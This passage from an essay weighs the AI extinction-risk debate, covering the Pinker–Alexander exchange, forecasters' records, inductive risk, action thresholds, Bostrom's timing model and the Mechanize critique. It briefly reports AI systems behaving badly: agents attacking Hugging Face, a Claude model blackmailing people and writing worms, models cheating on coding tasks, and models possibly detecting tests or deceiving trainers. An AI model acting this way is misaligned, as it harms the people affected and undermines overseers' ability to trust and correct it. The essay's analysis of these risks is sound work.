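Pinker (2026) replied six days later with *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* in the online magazine Quillette. He said he would "delope", as a duellist does by firing into the ground. He argued that a debate before an audience rewards clever put-downs and that its result depends on who buys the tickets. He liked Alexander's enthusiasm for bets, but thought people should bet on checkable predictions, not on how an audience will vote. He apologised for any offence and denied attacking Alexander personally, but stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are "preposterous",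 beginning with the machine that turns human bodies into paperclips.

According to the Chinese technology site IT之家, which was relaying a report by The Decoder, Pinker also admitted that he had underestimated how capable large language models would become and how reckless AI companies would be in releasing them. He found it ironic that many of those driving the AI race had been warning about its dangers. The risks he took seriously were bioterrorism, cyberattacks and AI agents without proper restraints. He wanted to address them with careful safety engineering, independent oversight, legal liability and human control.

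Pinker's admission about recklessness may matter more than the one about language models. In 2018 he relied on engineers being too sensible to hand control to an untested machine. If the companies are as careless as he now thinks, he needs another reason to expect them to stop in time. He can still consistently say that a very capable machine would have no wish to dominate anyone, but the usual argument for the AI risk claim doesn't depend on such a wish.

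Alexander replied with an open letter that went through Pinker's arguments and record, quoting doubts about progress that Pinker had expressed in 2019, 2022 and 2023. In 2022 Marcus had pointed out that GPT-3 could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and then one more. Pinker guessed that larger models would not manage it either, but Alexander predicted that they would, and GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker noted that a chatbot could not tell that a person alive in the morning and the evening had also been alive in the afternoon, and he doubted that the technology would "improve exponentially". Alexander wrote that by autumn 2026 an unreleased OpenAI model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

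In his September letter, Pinker had argued that any intelligent system is a mechanism that is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment. Alexander answered with a 2017 joke paper that "proves" no machine can ever be larger than a human, since size has many dimensions and a snake, for example, is long but not tall. But a cruise ship is still bigger than a person, and in the same everyday sense GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-2. He also cited research in which one general factor explained about 80% of the variation in AI models' scores on tests as different as grammar and software engineering.

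Alexander has the better of this part of the argument, but he too is reasoning from a past record. Each generation of GPT has been better than the last, so he expects the next few to be better still. This record is much closer to the subject than coffee or the millennium bug, because it covers successive versions of the same kind of system. He admits that progress will level off eventually, but says that nobody has a good argument for placing the limit at any particular point. That applies to points well above human ability as well as to points just below it. The record also supports only the premise that machines will outdo people at most intellectual work, and doesn't show that they would then kill anyone.

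Pinker returned to the subject in an essay on 23 November. He began by pointing out that 2027, which the scenario *AI 2027* 's authors had called their "modal (most likely) year", was about six weeks away, though he mentioned that their medians were somewhat later. The difference is important because the most likely single year may still be quite unlikely. If a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance and every other year less, 2027 is her modal year, but she still thinks there is an 80% chance that the event won't happen then. In the scenario, 2027 is also the year AI overtakes humans, and extinction comes in 2030.

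Pinker dismissed numerical estimates of doom as "moods with decimal points" (quoted in Robbins, 2026, *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl*). That is a good description of how people arrive at many of these numbers, but it fits low numbers equally well, and a person who won't give any number still has to decide how much to worry. Robbins, writing satire in the voice of the novelist Ayn Rand, observes that Pinker and Alexander both think AI is dangerous and want governments to regulate it but not ban it. They still disagree about how fast it should go, and IT之家 reports that Alexander wants an international agreement to slow AI down. Pinker was still arguing his side on 27 November, on a podcast episode that Shermer (2026) describes in *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* as a closer look at the doomsayers' arguments.

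### Whose forecasts have been better

Pinker's record on language models is poor, but people who warn about AI have made bad forecasts too. In 2001 Eliezer Yudkowsky's institute expected to build a superhuman AI between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they did within five years. Radiologists are still in demand. Both predictions overestimated how fast AI would advance. Neither was a warning of extinction, but fears of extinction often rest on expectations of rapid progress.

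In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus quotes the writer Casey Mock, who says that the doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". Mock thinks that they treat politicians as rational players in a game and so fail to foresee what impulsive ones will do. Marcus adds that they gave the AI companies free publicity by proclaiming that superhuman AI was imminent. "Nearly without exception" is too strong, though Mock may be right about the politics. Yudkowsky and others had long predicted that capable systems would break out of their makers' limits, and OpenAI's agents did roughly that when they attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. A Los Angeles Times columnist disputes even this example in *No, AI bots won't extinguish humanity on their own* (2026), saying that the humans in charge in such incidents had encouraged the behaviour and then stopped paying attention.

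Comparing people's answers to the same question is fairer and more informative than picking out each side's worst predictions. One such question was whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. In early 2022 Yudkowsky put the chance at 16% or more, and Paul Christiano, a less pessimistic safety researcher, put it at 8% or less. Later that year the Forecasting Research Institute asked a similar question in a tournament. Its superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, gave an average of 2.3%, and its experts gave 8.6%. In July 2025 systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal standard. All of these forecasters had thought this unlikely, but Yudkowsky had given it the highest probability.

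The superforecasters underestimated AI on other questions as well. They also gave one of the most reassuring estimates of extinction. The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026) reports the tournament's figure of 0.38% for extinction through AI by 2100, and contrasts it with that of another group of nine forecasters, who gave a 30.5% chance that AI would kill most of humanity by 2200. The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the newspaper's readers that the superforecasters were probably closer to the truth, but that the spread shows how clueless everyone is. The two groups estimated different events over different periods, which explains some of the spread but surely not all of it.

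When the institute checked the tournament's short-term questions in 2025, it found no clear relationship between how accurate people had been and how worried they were about extinction. The fact that the superforecasters were too slow to see what AI could do therefore doesn't clearly justify raising their 0.38% estimate. Either predicting short-term results, such as that of a mathematics contest, takes different judgement from predicting extinction, or there were too few short-term questions to reveal a relationship.

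Michael Vermeer, who studies the security risks of new technology at the research organisation RAND, told the Los Angeles Times that forecasts of extinction are better understood as "prophecies", because they all involve critical assumptions that nobody can test. He and his colleagues had examined whether AI could exterminate humanity with nuclear weapons, pathogens or changes to the climate. They found the obstacles very large but could not rule it out. His complaint applies equally to forecasts of safety. If Hubinger's 10% risk over ten years were spread evenly, he would give humanity about a 99% chance of surviving any single year. A sceptic who put the risk at zero would give it 100%, so another year without a catastrophe would hardly help anyone choose between the two forecasts.

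## How the costs of being wrong set the burden of proof

Governments and companies have to decide what to do about AI while forecasters disagree about how dangerous it is. How much evidence they need depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so the same evidence can be enough for one decision but not for another.

### Drugs, belt buckles and rats

The American philosopher Richard Rudner argued in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953) that how strong the evidence must be before a scientist accepts a hypothesis depends on how serious a mistake would be. No amount of evidence makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. Rudner illustrated this with two factory inspections. An inspector must be very confident that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient before passing it, but can pass a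 batch of belt buckles with much less confidence because a defective buckle wouldn't kill anyone. Rudner also wondered how sure the Manhattan Project's scientists had wanted to be that their first bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether they had ever asked themselves the question in those terms.

One objection is that scientists should only report how probable something is and let others decide what to do about it. Rudner replied that a scientist who reports a probability has accepted the hypothesis that the figure is right, and could be wrong about that too. This doesn't quite answer the objection, since a listener can take a figure like Hubinger's 10% and apply her own view of how bad each error would be. But scientists often give advice in a cruder form than a probability. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, defends Rudner's conclusion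 for scientists who advise governments, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. An adviser who tells a minister that an AI model is safe enough to release has already weighed the consequences of error, even if he doesn't mention them.

Nearly fifty years after Rudner, Heather Douglas extended his argument to the earlier stages of research in her paper *Inductive Risk and Values in Science*. Inductive risk, a term she took from the philosopher Carl Hempel, is the chance of being wrong in accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. Her example was dioxins, toxic pollutants that regulators judge partly by experiments on rats. With a strict statistical test, researchers will seldom blame dioxin for a cancer it didn't cause, but they will miss some that it did, and governments will regulate it too little. A laxer test makes the opposite mistake more common, and industry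 pays for needless rules. In any given experiment, reducing one kind of error increases the other. A larger experiment would reduce both, but a two-year cancer study with 200 rats cost about $3 million.

Even classifying tumours under a microscope involved this kind of choice. In 1978, scientists at Dow Chemical published a study of liver tumours in female rats exposed to dioxin. Other pathologists re-examined the slides in 1980 for the US Environmental Protection Agency and in 1990 at the paper industry's request, and the three tumour counts differed. The seven pathologists in 1990 disagreed with one another and settled doubtful cases by majority vote. Counting every doubtful growth as harmless makes dioxin look safer than counting them all as cancer, and Douglas thinks pathologists should consider the consequences of their mistakes in either direction.

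Some philosophers and scientists dislike letting the costs of being wrong set the burden of proof. Brian MacGillivray wants risk assessors to aim only at the truth and leave values to a separate stage of the decision. *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values* (Hicks, Magnus and Wright, 2019) replies that inquiry involves trade-offs that no formal method can resolve. MacGillivray's rule would make it easier for outsiders to separate the facts in a conclusion from the values, but it doesn't help a pathologist decide what to do with an ambiguous slide.

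How serious a mistake would be affects only how much evidence is needed to accept a hypothesis, not whether it is true. Hempel held that a value judgement can neither support nor undermine a hypothesis.

### Deciding and believing

In 2007 the psychologists Ulrike Hahn and Mike Oaksford argued that scholars had been too quick to apply the legal burden of proof to ordinary argument. A court has to convict or acquit, so it needs a rule for cases the evidence doesn't settle. People who are only discussing whether something is true don't have to reach a verdict, and can become a little more or less confident with each argument they hear.

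*Burdens Of Persuasion And Proof In Everyday Argumentation* (2010) defends borrowing the idea of a burden of proof from law with an example from John Henry Wigmore, an American authority on the law of evidence. One man wants an investor to put money into his property, and another man opposes it. If the investor remains in doubt, he will keep his money, so the first man bears what Wigmore called "the risk of nonpersuasion". The example shows that burdens exist outside the law, but it also supports Hahn and Oaksford, because the burden arises only from the investor's need to decide. If the three men were only discussing whether the property would rise in value, neither side would lose anything if the listener stayed in doubt.

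At present, companies may build advanced AI unless someone stops them, so people who want a halt bear the risk of nonpersuasion, meaning that they lose if lawmakers are unsure. This doesn't establish who ought to bear that risk.

### The action threshold

If burdens belong to decisions, it should be possible to work out how much evidence a particular decision needs. Suppose that a catastrophe would cause a loss *L* and that its probability is *p*. A precaution costs *C* whether or not the danger is real, and it removes a fraction *r* of the expected loss. On average it saves *p* × *r* × *L*, so it is worth taking when

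*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*, or *p* > *C*/(*rL*).

The figure *C*/(*rL*) is the action threshold, the probability of harm above which the precaution is worth its cost. The cost includes everything people give up, not just money.

The table uses made-up numbers. It sets the loss at 1,000 units and assumes that each precaution would remove half of it.

| Precaution | Cost | Action threshold |
|---|---|---|
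| A research programme | 0.1 | 0.02% |
| Mandatory safety tests | 1 | 0.2% |
| A long ban on advanced AI | 100 | 20% |

On these numbers, someone who accepted the superforecasters' 0.38% should support funding the research and requiring the tests, but oppose the ban. So should someone who accepted Hubinger's 10%, even though it is 26 times as high. Someone at 0.1% would support only the research, and someone at 25% would support all three measures. The same evidence can therefore justify one policy and not another, so a critic of the tests has to do more than show that it is too weak to justify a ban.

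Vorms and Hahn's *In the space of reasonable doubt* (2019) gives a more everyday example. A woman who thinks it will probably stay dry may still take a light umbrella, but she wouldn't carry her heavy plants out to the roof for the rain to water unless rain were much more likely. Vorms and Hahn conclude that nobody can say how much doubt is reasonable without knowing the decision. They add that someone whose confidence falls short of what the decision requires doesn't have to reject the hypothesis and may look for more evidence instead.

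The threshold also affects which side loses when the evidence is poor. Take a senator who starts from 1.9%, the figure that Laplace's rule gives after fifty false alarms. Opponents of the tests have to give her a reason to go below 0.2%, so pointing out that nobody has proved the danger will not persuade her. Supporters of the ban need to get her above 20%. The burden of proof is therefore on the opponents of the tests and the supporters of the ban, although the danger is the same.

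Low thresholds also produce many false alarms. Someone who took precautions against every danger with a probability just above 0.2% would act needlessly about 499 times in 500 and still be right to act. A long record of needless precautions is no argument against the next one if they were all minor and the disaster they guarded against was bad enough.

The same reasoning supports a high threshold for criminal conviction. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, a jury should convict only when the probability of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%. *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof* (2018) warns that a 91% standard would not necessarily produce ten wrongful acquittals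 for each wrongful conviction. The ratio also depends on how well juries tell the guilty from the innocent.

People argue a lot about *p* and much less about *r*, which can matter just as much. If Chinese companies carried on, an American ban might remove only a tenth of the expected loss. The threshold would then be 100%, so the ban would not be worth its cost even if catastrophe were certain without it. If the ban removed nine-tenths of the loss, the threshold would be about 11%. The threshold for one precaution also depends on which others are already in place. If the tests had already halved the danger and the ban would halve what was left, the threshold for adding the ban would rise from 20% to 40%.

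### Price and the Challenger launch

The philosopher Huw Price, who wanted people to care about both present and future risks, applies this kind of reasoning to public debate. He argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He wants a slogan for this principle as memorable as "correlation is not causation", and suggests "big bang, low bar".

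Price borrows a comparison from Douglas. An emergency room treats many people for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one would be worse. A criminal court lets some guilty people go to avoid the worse mistake of convicting an innocent one. Price concludes that the burden of proof should be unequal when one mistake would be much worse than the other.

His main example is the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The O-rings, elastic seals in the booster rockets, failed after a cold night. Six months earlier Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at the supplier, Thiokol, had warned managers in a memo that the seals could cause a catastrophe and loss of life. The day before the launch, with temperatures forecast to fall below freezing, Boisjoly and four colleagues argued for hours that it was too dangerous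 to go ahead. Thiokol's managers agreed at first and recommended a delay, but they overruled their engineers after one NASA official said he was "appalled" and another asked, "When do you want me to launch – next April?"

The burden of proof had shifted during the argument. Thiokol's engineers were used to having to prove that a shuttle was ready to fly. Robert Lund, the company's vice president for engineering, told the presidential commission on the accident that they had found themselves trying to prove that it was *not* ready, and could not. Their evidence was probably too weak for that, but they should not have needed proof, because waiting for a warmer day would have removed much of the danger and done little harm.

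NASA's managers told the commission that they aimed for no more than one catastrophic failure in 100,000 launches. When Richard Feynman, a physicist on the commission, asked NASA's engineers, they put the risk at about one in 100. The shuttles flew 135 missions and two ended in disaster, so the engineers were much closer.

Price admits that AI differs from the Challenger case in some ways. Boisjoly and his colleagues had designed the part they were worried about, while the AI systems that people fear most don't exist yet. NASA had procedures for hearing its engineers' advice, though they failed, and nobody has built equivalents for AI. The largest difference is that an AI catastrophe could kill eight billion people, whereas the Challenger disaster killed seven. Price suggests the record of commercial aviation, which he puts at about one serious accident in 10 million flights, as a very crude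 upper limit on the acceptable risk.

Because ignoring a real danger would do so much harm, he says, the bar for setting the concern aside is "exceedingly high". He thinks *Nature* ignored this in its editorial against doomsday talk. He is also sceptical of experts in the field who dismiss the danger, and asks whether they have realistically estimated the chance that they are wrong. With new risks, he advises people to listen to those who know the subject, to expect unwelcome advice, and not to be surprised when others with interests at stake attack the motives of those who give it.

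The principle is sound, but the Challenger example makes the case for it look stronger than it is. People remember the Challenger because it exploded, and they forget the launches that went well after somebody had objected. The engineers also wanted a short delay because of a particular fault, which is much easier to justify than an open-ended ban. The comparison with airlines is also flawed, because a risk may be worth examining and still be acceptable. A patient may agree to an operation that kills one person in a hundred because she would be worse off without it. How much risk to accept from AI depends partly on its benefits, which Price leaves out.

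### Pascal's mugging

If a larger loss always lowers the bar, anyone can justify any action by naming a large enough loss, because the action threshold in the formula falls towards zero as *L* grows. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. In Nick Bostrom's 2009 version, an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with a fabulous reward. Pascal doesn't believe him, but the mugger can keep raising the reward until even a minute chance of it seems worth more than the wallet.

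Price calls this a reasonable point. He replies that any practical answer must rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm, and the mugger has none. He adds that the probabilities people claim for an AI disaster are very far from tiny. This second reply is effective against anyone who accepts even 0.38%, because the tests pass at 0.2% without any astronomical loss. It won't satisfy someone who thinks all such figures are worthless.

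Another reply concerns *r*. When a probability is tiny, there is often no reason to think a precaution would lower it rather than raise it. For all Pascal knows, the mugger is testing him and will reward him only if he keeps his wallet. People who propose a precaution against AI need some evidence that it would help, and the size of the catastrophe doesn't provide it.

The mugging does expose a weakness in the table, because the results depend on an arbitrary value for *L*. If counting all the people who might live in future raises *L* from 1,000 to a million, the long ban passes at 0.02%, which was the threshold for the research programme when *L* was 1,000. Two people could agree on every fact about AI and still disagree about a ban because only one of them counts people who have not been born.

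### The cost of waiting

NASA would have lost little by waiting for warmer weather to launch Challenger, but delaying superintelligence might do much more harm. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that superintelligence could cure diseases and reverse ageing, while about 170,000 people die every day without it. Bostrom takes the danger seriously, but he rejects the idea that developing superintelligence is like playing Russian roulette. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who may die on the operating table but will certainly die without surgery.

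In his simplest model, people alive today have an average of 40 years left. If superintelligence went well, everyone's risk of dying would fall to that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year, which gives a life expectancy of around 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that launching it kills everyone at once, a launch today gives the average person an expected (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years, which is more than 40 as long as *x* is below about 97%.

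This figure depends on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. The figure also comes from comparing launching now with never launching, although people could wait while researchers made the system safer.

Bostrom therefore works out how long to wait. If the initial risk is low, the best choice is usually to launch at once. If it is higher, it is better to wait, though typically for less than ten years. The best wait is longest when safety research progresses fairly slowly, because fast progress soon makes further waiting unnecessary and very slow progress means that waiting reduces the risk little. If the risk is extreme and research makes almost no progress, the best choice is never to launch. In many versions of the model, it is best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before full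 use, because researchers can learn most from the finished system. Where tests are possible, Bostrom would use their results to decide how long the pause lasts.

The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has proposed a much longer wait. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, partly by slowing research and making the companies more open. Bostrom's simplest assumptions allow a rough estimate of the effect. Suppose that superintelligence were ready today and people had a constant 1 in 40 chance of dying each year. About 30% of them would die during a 14-year delay. Even if the delay removed all the danger, it would lengthen the average life only if a launch today carried a risk above about 29%. If superintelligence added only 20 years of life, that threshold would fall to about 10%.

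All these calculations leave out future generations. In 2003 Bostrom himself showed that if they count, even a very long delay can in theory be the best choice, provided it lowers the risk of extinction. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he warned that a full verdict would have to consider other important factors.

Average lifespan is also a poor guide to what people would accept. Bostrom grants that few would agree to a coin toss that either doubled their remaining years or killed them at once, and when he allows for such caution, the best delays become longer. A heart patient also consents to her own operation, whereas a company that launched superintelligence would be choosing for everyone. In *Full speed ahead*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström calls Bostrom's paper an argument for accelerationism, a position he finds "abhorrent" in present circumstances.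 The label is only partly fair, since Bostrom often recommends a pause at the end. Häggström, who mentions that he is 58, is evidently not impatient for superintelligence, although on Bostrom's reasoning older people should be more impatient than younger ones.

Bostrom is right that delay can kill people, so both kinds of error may do great harm. This raises *C*, and therefore the threshold, for any precaution that delays a useful technology. It makes a long ban much harder to justify, but it hardly affects the case for safety research or for tests that take a few weeks.

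### Attention and belief

A terrible danger deserves attention even when it is improbable, but its severity doesn't make it more probable, and Price's slogan is easily misused to suggest that it does. Someone who puts the risk at 0.3% should support the tests in the table without raising that estimate.

Price could accept all this, since he says he isn't taking sides on whether the danger is real. Yet he also wants people to be sceptical of experts who dismiss it, which comes close to telling them what to believe. His advice makes most sense as a point about how sure those experts can be. A critic who opposes even the research programme because the catastrophe is improbable must be more than 99.98% sure that it won't happen. Such confidence is possible, since people are at least that sure that Martians won't invade next year.

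But a critic also has to allow for mistakes in her own reasoning. Suppose she argues that the risk is one in a million, but thinks there is a 1% chance that her argument is flawed, in which case she would put the risk at 5%. Her overall estimate should then be about 1% of 5%, or 0.05%. This is 500 times her original figure, and enough to justify the research, though not the tests. People who are nearly certain of doom should make the same allowance, which would lower their estimates.

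### Priors instead of burdens

All these calculations need a probability, so perhaps people should argue about that instead of about burdens. An effective altruist who disliked the debate over who had the burden of proof on an AI pause proposed that each side state and justify its prior, the probability it starts with before considering the evidence in dispute.

The proposal's author thought that talk of burdens ends conversations, because it implies that one side has nothing to do. Such talk can also hide an assumption. Someone might say that the burden is on people who favour a vaccine, because it is unusual to put things into one's body. This treats the vaccine as a typical case of putting something into the body, and if the speaker had to defend that as a prior, others could suggest a better comparison. In the debate about AI, one person may start from the record of new technologies in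 general, another from the danger of an asteroid on course for the Earth, and a third from surveys of experts. A great deal depends on the choice of starting point, as the historian found when she counted old alarms, so people should make it openly.

Other people objected that if one person says his prior is low and another says hers is high, they may decide that both views are equally valid and stop there. Another suggestion was to keep the burden of proof but place it on anyone who wants to convince others of a claim. Under this rule, both sides in the AI debate would usually need to provide some evidence, since "AI will not kill us" is also a claim.

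Stating priors improves discussions of whether the danger is real, in which, as Hahn and Oaksford pointed out, nobody has to reach a verdict. Decisions require more. Two senators who both put the risk at 1% may vote differently on mandatory tests because they disagree about what the tests would cost. The Senate also has to vote, or decline to, before everyone's estimates converge, and if a bill fails, the companies can carry on as before.

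## The case that those who warn must supply the evidence

Many sceptics think the burden of proof rightly falls on people who want to restrict AI, and that until those people produce evidence, companies need not prove that anything is safe. They argue that the claim of AI risk is extraordinary, that nobody can test it, that the probabilities people attach to it are guesses, and that lawmakers should know more before they act.

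### Extraordinary claims

The astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the saying "extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence" in 1980. Chilson (2026) applies it to Yudkowsky and Soares' book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review for the libertarian magazine Reason. He reads them as claiming that AI research will inevitably produce superintelligent machines, and that these will inevitably kill everyone. He complains that they support this with "a daisy chain of thought experiments".

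The philosopher David Thorstad makes the argument more carefully in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), which discusses the idea that self-improving AI will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. "Quickly" means within years or months at the most, according to the Global Priorities Institute's *Summary* of the paper. Growth that keeps accelerating for so long is very rare, so Thorstad wants many excellent reasons before expecting it.

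He also gives reasons to expect slower growth. Good ideas become harder to find. The chip industry, for example, came to need more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip. A process can go only as fast as its slowest step, and energy and materials are limited. In games such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only steady improvements in play.

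Sagan's saying has an exact meaning in terms of likelihood ratios. To find the odds a person should end up with, multiply the odds she started with by the likelihood ratio of the evidence:

odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio.

A probability of 1 in 10,000 means odds of 1 to 9,999. To bring someone from there to even odds, the evidence has to be 9,999 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false. The table shows the approximate likelihood ratios needed to reach 50% and the two made-up action thresholds, 0.2% for mandatory tests and 20% for a long ban.

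| Starting probability | To reach 0.2% | To reach 20% | To reach 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 250,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | 2,500 | 10,000 |
| 1 in 52 | Already above | 13 | 51 |

Someone who starts at a probability of one in a million will probably never see evidence good enough for a ban. Two independent warnings would be enough for someone who starts at 1 in 52, the figure from Laplace's rule, if both came from people as selective as the man in the earlier example, whose word had a likelihood ratio of 6. Most of the disagreement is therefore about the starting probability, which the saying doesn't specify.

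People also easily misjudge which evidence is strong. If a newspaper reports that ticket number 4,217,883 has won a lottery with ten million tickets, readers rightly believe it, even though the prior probability was one in ten million. Even if the paper misprints one result in a thousand, it would hardly ever print that particular number by mistake, so the likelihood ratio is about ten billion. Arguments about the future are much weaker evidence. Chilson has a point about thought experiments, because a clever person can build a persuasive case for a false conclusion, so hearing a persuasive case multiplies the odds by far less than the newspaper report does.

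But he and Thorstad both attack claims much stronger than the AI risk claim. "Everyone will die" requires far more evidence than "there is a 2% chance that everyone will die". The danger also doesn't depend on a singularity. A system that took twenty years to overtake people at most intellectual work could still have the wrong goals, and Pachocki thinks it would only have to surpass enough human abilities to be dangerous. Someone could accept everything Thorstad writes about growth and still think the danger is worth worrying about. But they should worry less, because slower growth would give people more time to notice trouble and respond.

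A low prior needs reasons, and those reasons can become outdated. Dubhashi and Lappin (2017) complained in *Communications of the ACM*, a magazine for computer scientists, that much if not all of the case for existential risk seemed to rest on "mere logical possibility". They wanted a credible estimate of the risk and an understanding of how it would arise, as scientists have for climate change. They judged the probability of a singularity to be exceedingly small, at least in the foreseeable future. They pointed out that recent progress had come mostly in narrow tasks with plenty of labelled data, that learning from unlabelled data was still a major unsolved problem, and that the systems did not improve themselves.

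Language models have since learned from enormous amounts of unlabelled text, and a single model can now write code, translate and pass law exams. METR's researchers found that AI had helped make Anthropic's progress roughly twice as fast. Anyone who shared Dubhashi and Lappin's reasons in 2017 should have a higher prior today. But the doubling also fits Thorstad's view, since a company can double its speed once and then hit a bottleneck.

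Weak evidence for a claim leaves a person's confidence in it unchanged, unless strong evidence should have appeared by now if the claim were true. In that case, she has a reason to lower her confidence.

### A claim that nobody can test

Andreessen complained in 2023 that the position of those who fear extinction was "non-scientific". He asked what the testable hypothesis was, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know they were getting into a danger zone. He said the usual answer was only "You can't prove it won't happen!" Karl Popper, the philosopher who made this kind of question famous, held that a scientific theory must rule something out, so that an observation could show it to be wrong.

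Barnett and the other founders of Mechanize developed the complaint in November 2025, taking Yudkowsky and Soares' book as the nearest thing to a standard case for doom. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that AI systems trained by methods like today's will end up with preferences very different from ours, and that once powerful enough, they will kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The founders accept that it would be unreasonable to demand an unfriendly superintelligence as proof, but they want a theory that makes predictions about earlier systems. Millions of people use AI every day, often in situations unlike anything in its training, and they rarely if ever catch it plotting to kill everyone.

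Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a chatbot's friendliness is not much evidence, because its makers trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues answer that one could say the same about a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. He might be generous, or he might be planning to poison everybody, but nobody should take the second possibility seriously without specific evidence.

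The comparison leaves out why people trust the colleague. They have eaten other people's cookies all their lives without coming to harm. Nobody picked him from millions of candidates because he looked generous, whereas training selects a chatbot in something like that way.

The complaint does expose an inconsistency, however. An online appendix to the book lists cases in which AI models behaved badly, including a Claude model that blackmailed people and wrote computer worms, another that cheated on coding tasks, and xAI's Grok, which called itself "MechaHitler". Yudkowsky and Soares count these cases as evidence of danger, so good behaviour has to count as at least some evidence of safety.

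If one test result should make someone more worried about AI, the rules of probability require that the opposite result make her less worried. Suppose a woman puts the danger at 10%. She thinks models have a 90% chance of misbehaving in tests if the danger is real and a 60% chance if it isn't. If they misbehave, her estimate should rise to about 14%. If they behave well, it should fall to about 3%. Weighted by how likely she thought each result was, these two estimates average to the 10% she began with.

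Barnett and colleagues also say that the items on the list are distinctly human vices, and so support a theory of "human drives" better than one of alien drives. A forum user called S.K., who replied to the essay point by point, mentions that OpenAI's GPT-4o developed a persona obsessed with spirals, which does not sound very human. S.K. adds that even if the drives are human, aligning AI could be no easier than it would have been to stop the Germans from embracing Nazism. This seems right, because a very powerful machine with ordinary human failings would not be reassuring.

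S.K.'s explanation for why nobody has caught an AI rebelling is less satisfying. He says that no existing model could survive without people, so it would gain nothing by rebelling, and that the best models can probably detect when someone is testing them. This may be true, but it means that good behaviour proves very little until it is too late to matter, which is what the critics object to.

A forecast that nobody can test may still rest on premises that people can test. Researchers can check whether a model behaves differently when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, whether punishing it for cheating stops the cheating or only makes it harder to detect, and whether a fix for one generation of models still works in the next. None of these experiments could prove that an AI will kill everyone, but a run of reassuring results would make the usual argument much less convincing.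 People who accept the AI risk claim should say in advance which results would reassure them and by how much.

Some readers of the Mechanize essay objected that a logical argument is evidence too. One wrote that if he can think of a way for a model to deceive its trainers, a superhuman model might think of one too. This argument shows that such deception is possible, so Dubhashi and Lappin's point applies here as well.

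Barnett and colleagues also argue that AI can be made safe as cars and aeroplanes were, by building successive versions and correcting the faults. They point out that OpenAI's models became much more controllable this way from GPT-1 to GPT-5. Yudkowsky and Soares think this approach will fail once a system is strong enough to defeat humanity, because people will get only one try. Barnett and colleagues see no reason to expect such a sharp line. They say Microsoft is too powerful for anyone to switch off easily but not powerful enough to take over the world, and that AI systems will pass through a similar stage. If they are right, more capable systems should keep getting easier to control, and a generation that was harder to control than the last would be evidence against them.

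Andreessen wrote that AI is code "controlled by people", with no goals, and no more likely to come alive than a toaster. He too should have to say what would falsify his view. A reasonable answer would be software that disobeyed its instructions and broke into another company's computers.

### Numbers without a method

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should ignore forecasts of extinction by AI because nobody has a sound way of making them. They do not object to forecasting in general.

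Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers, and using different data might change the estimate by 20%. People have tried to estimate the risk of human extinction from AI using animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that killed large numbers of people. Narayanan and Kapoor say that none of these is evidence about whether companies can build a superintelligence or would lose control of it.

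A good theory can make up for a lack of past cases. No asteroid has wiped out humanity, but scientists have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often large ones should occur. With data from nuclear tests, they can also estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin agriculture. These estimates are possible because an asteroid is a purely physical system, whereas nobody has equations for technological progress or for how governments will respond to it.

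That leaves personal judgement. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the AI experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The middle half of the superforecasters' estimates ranged from almost zero to 1%. Participants had spent months trying to persuade one another and could win money for succeeding, but few changed their minds.

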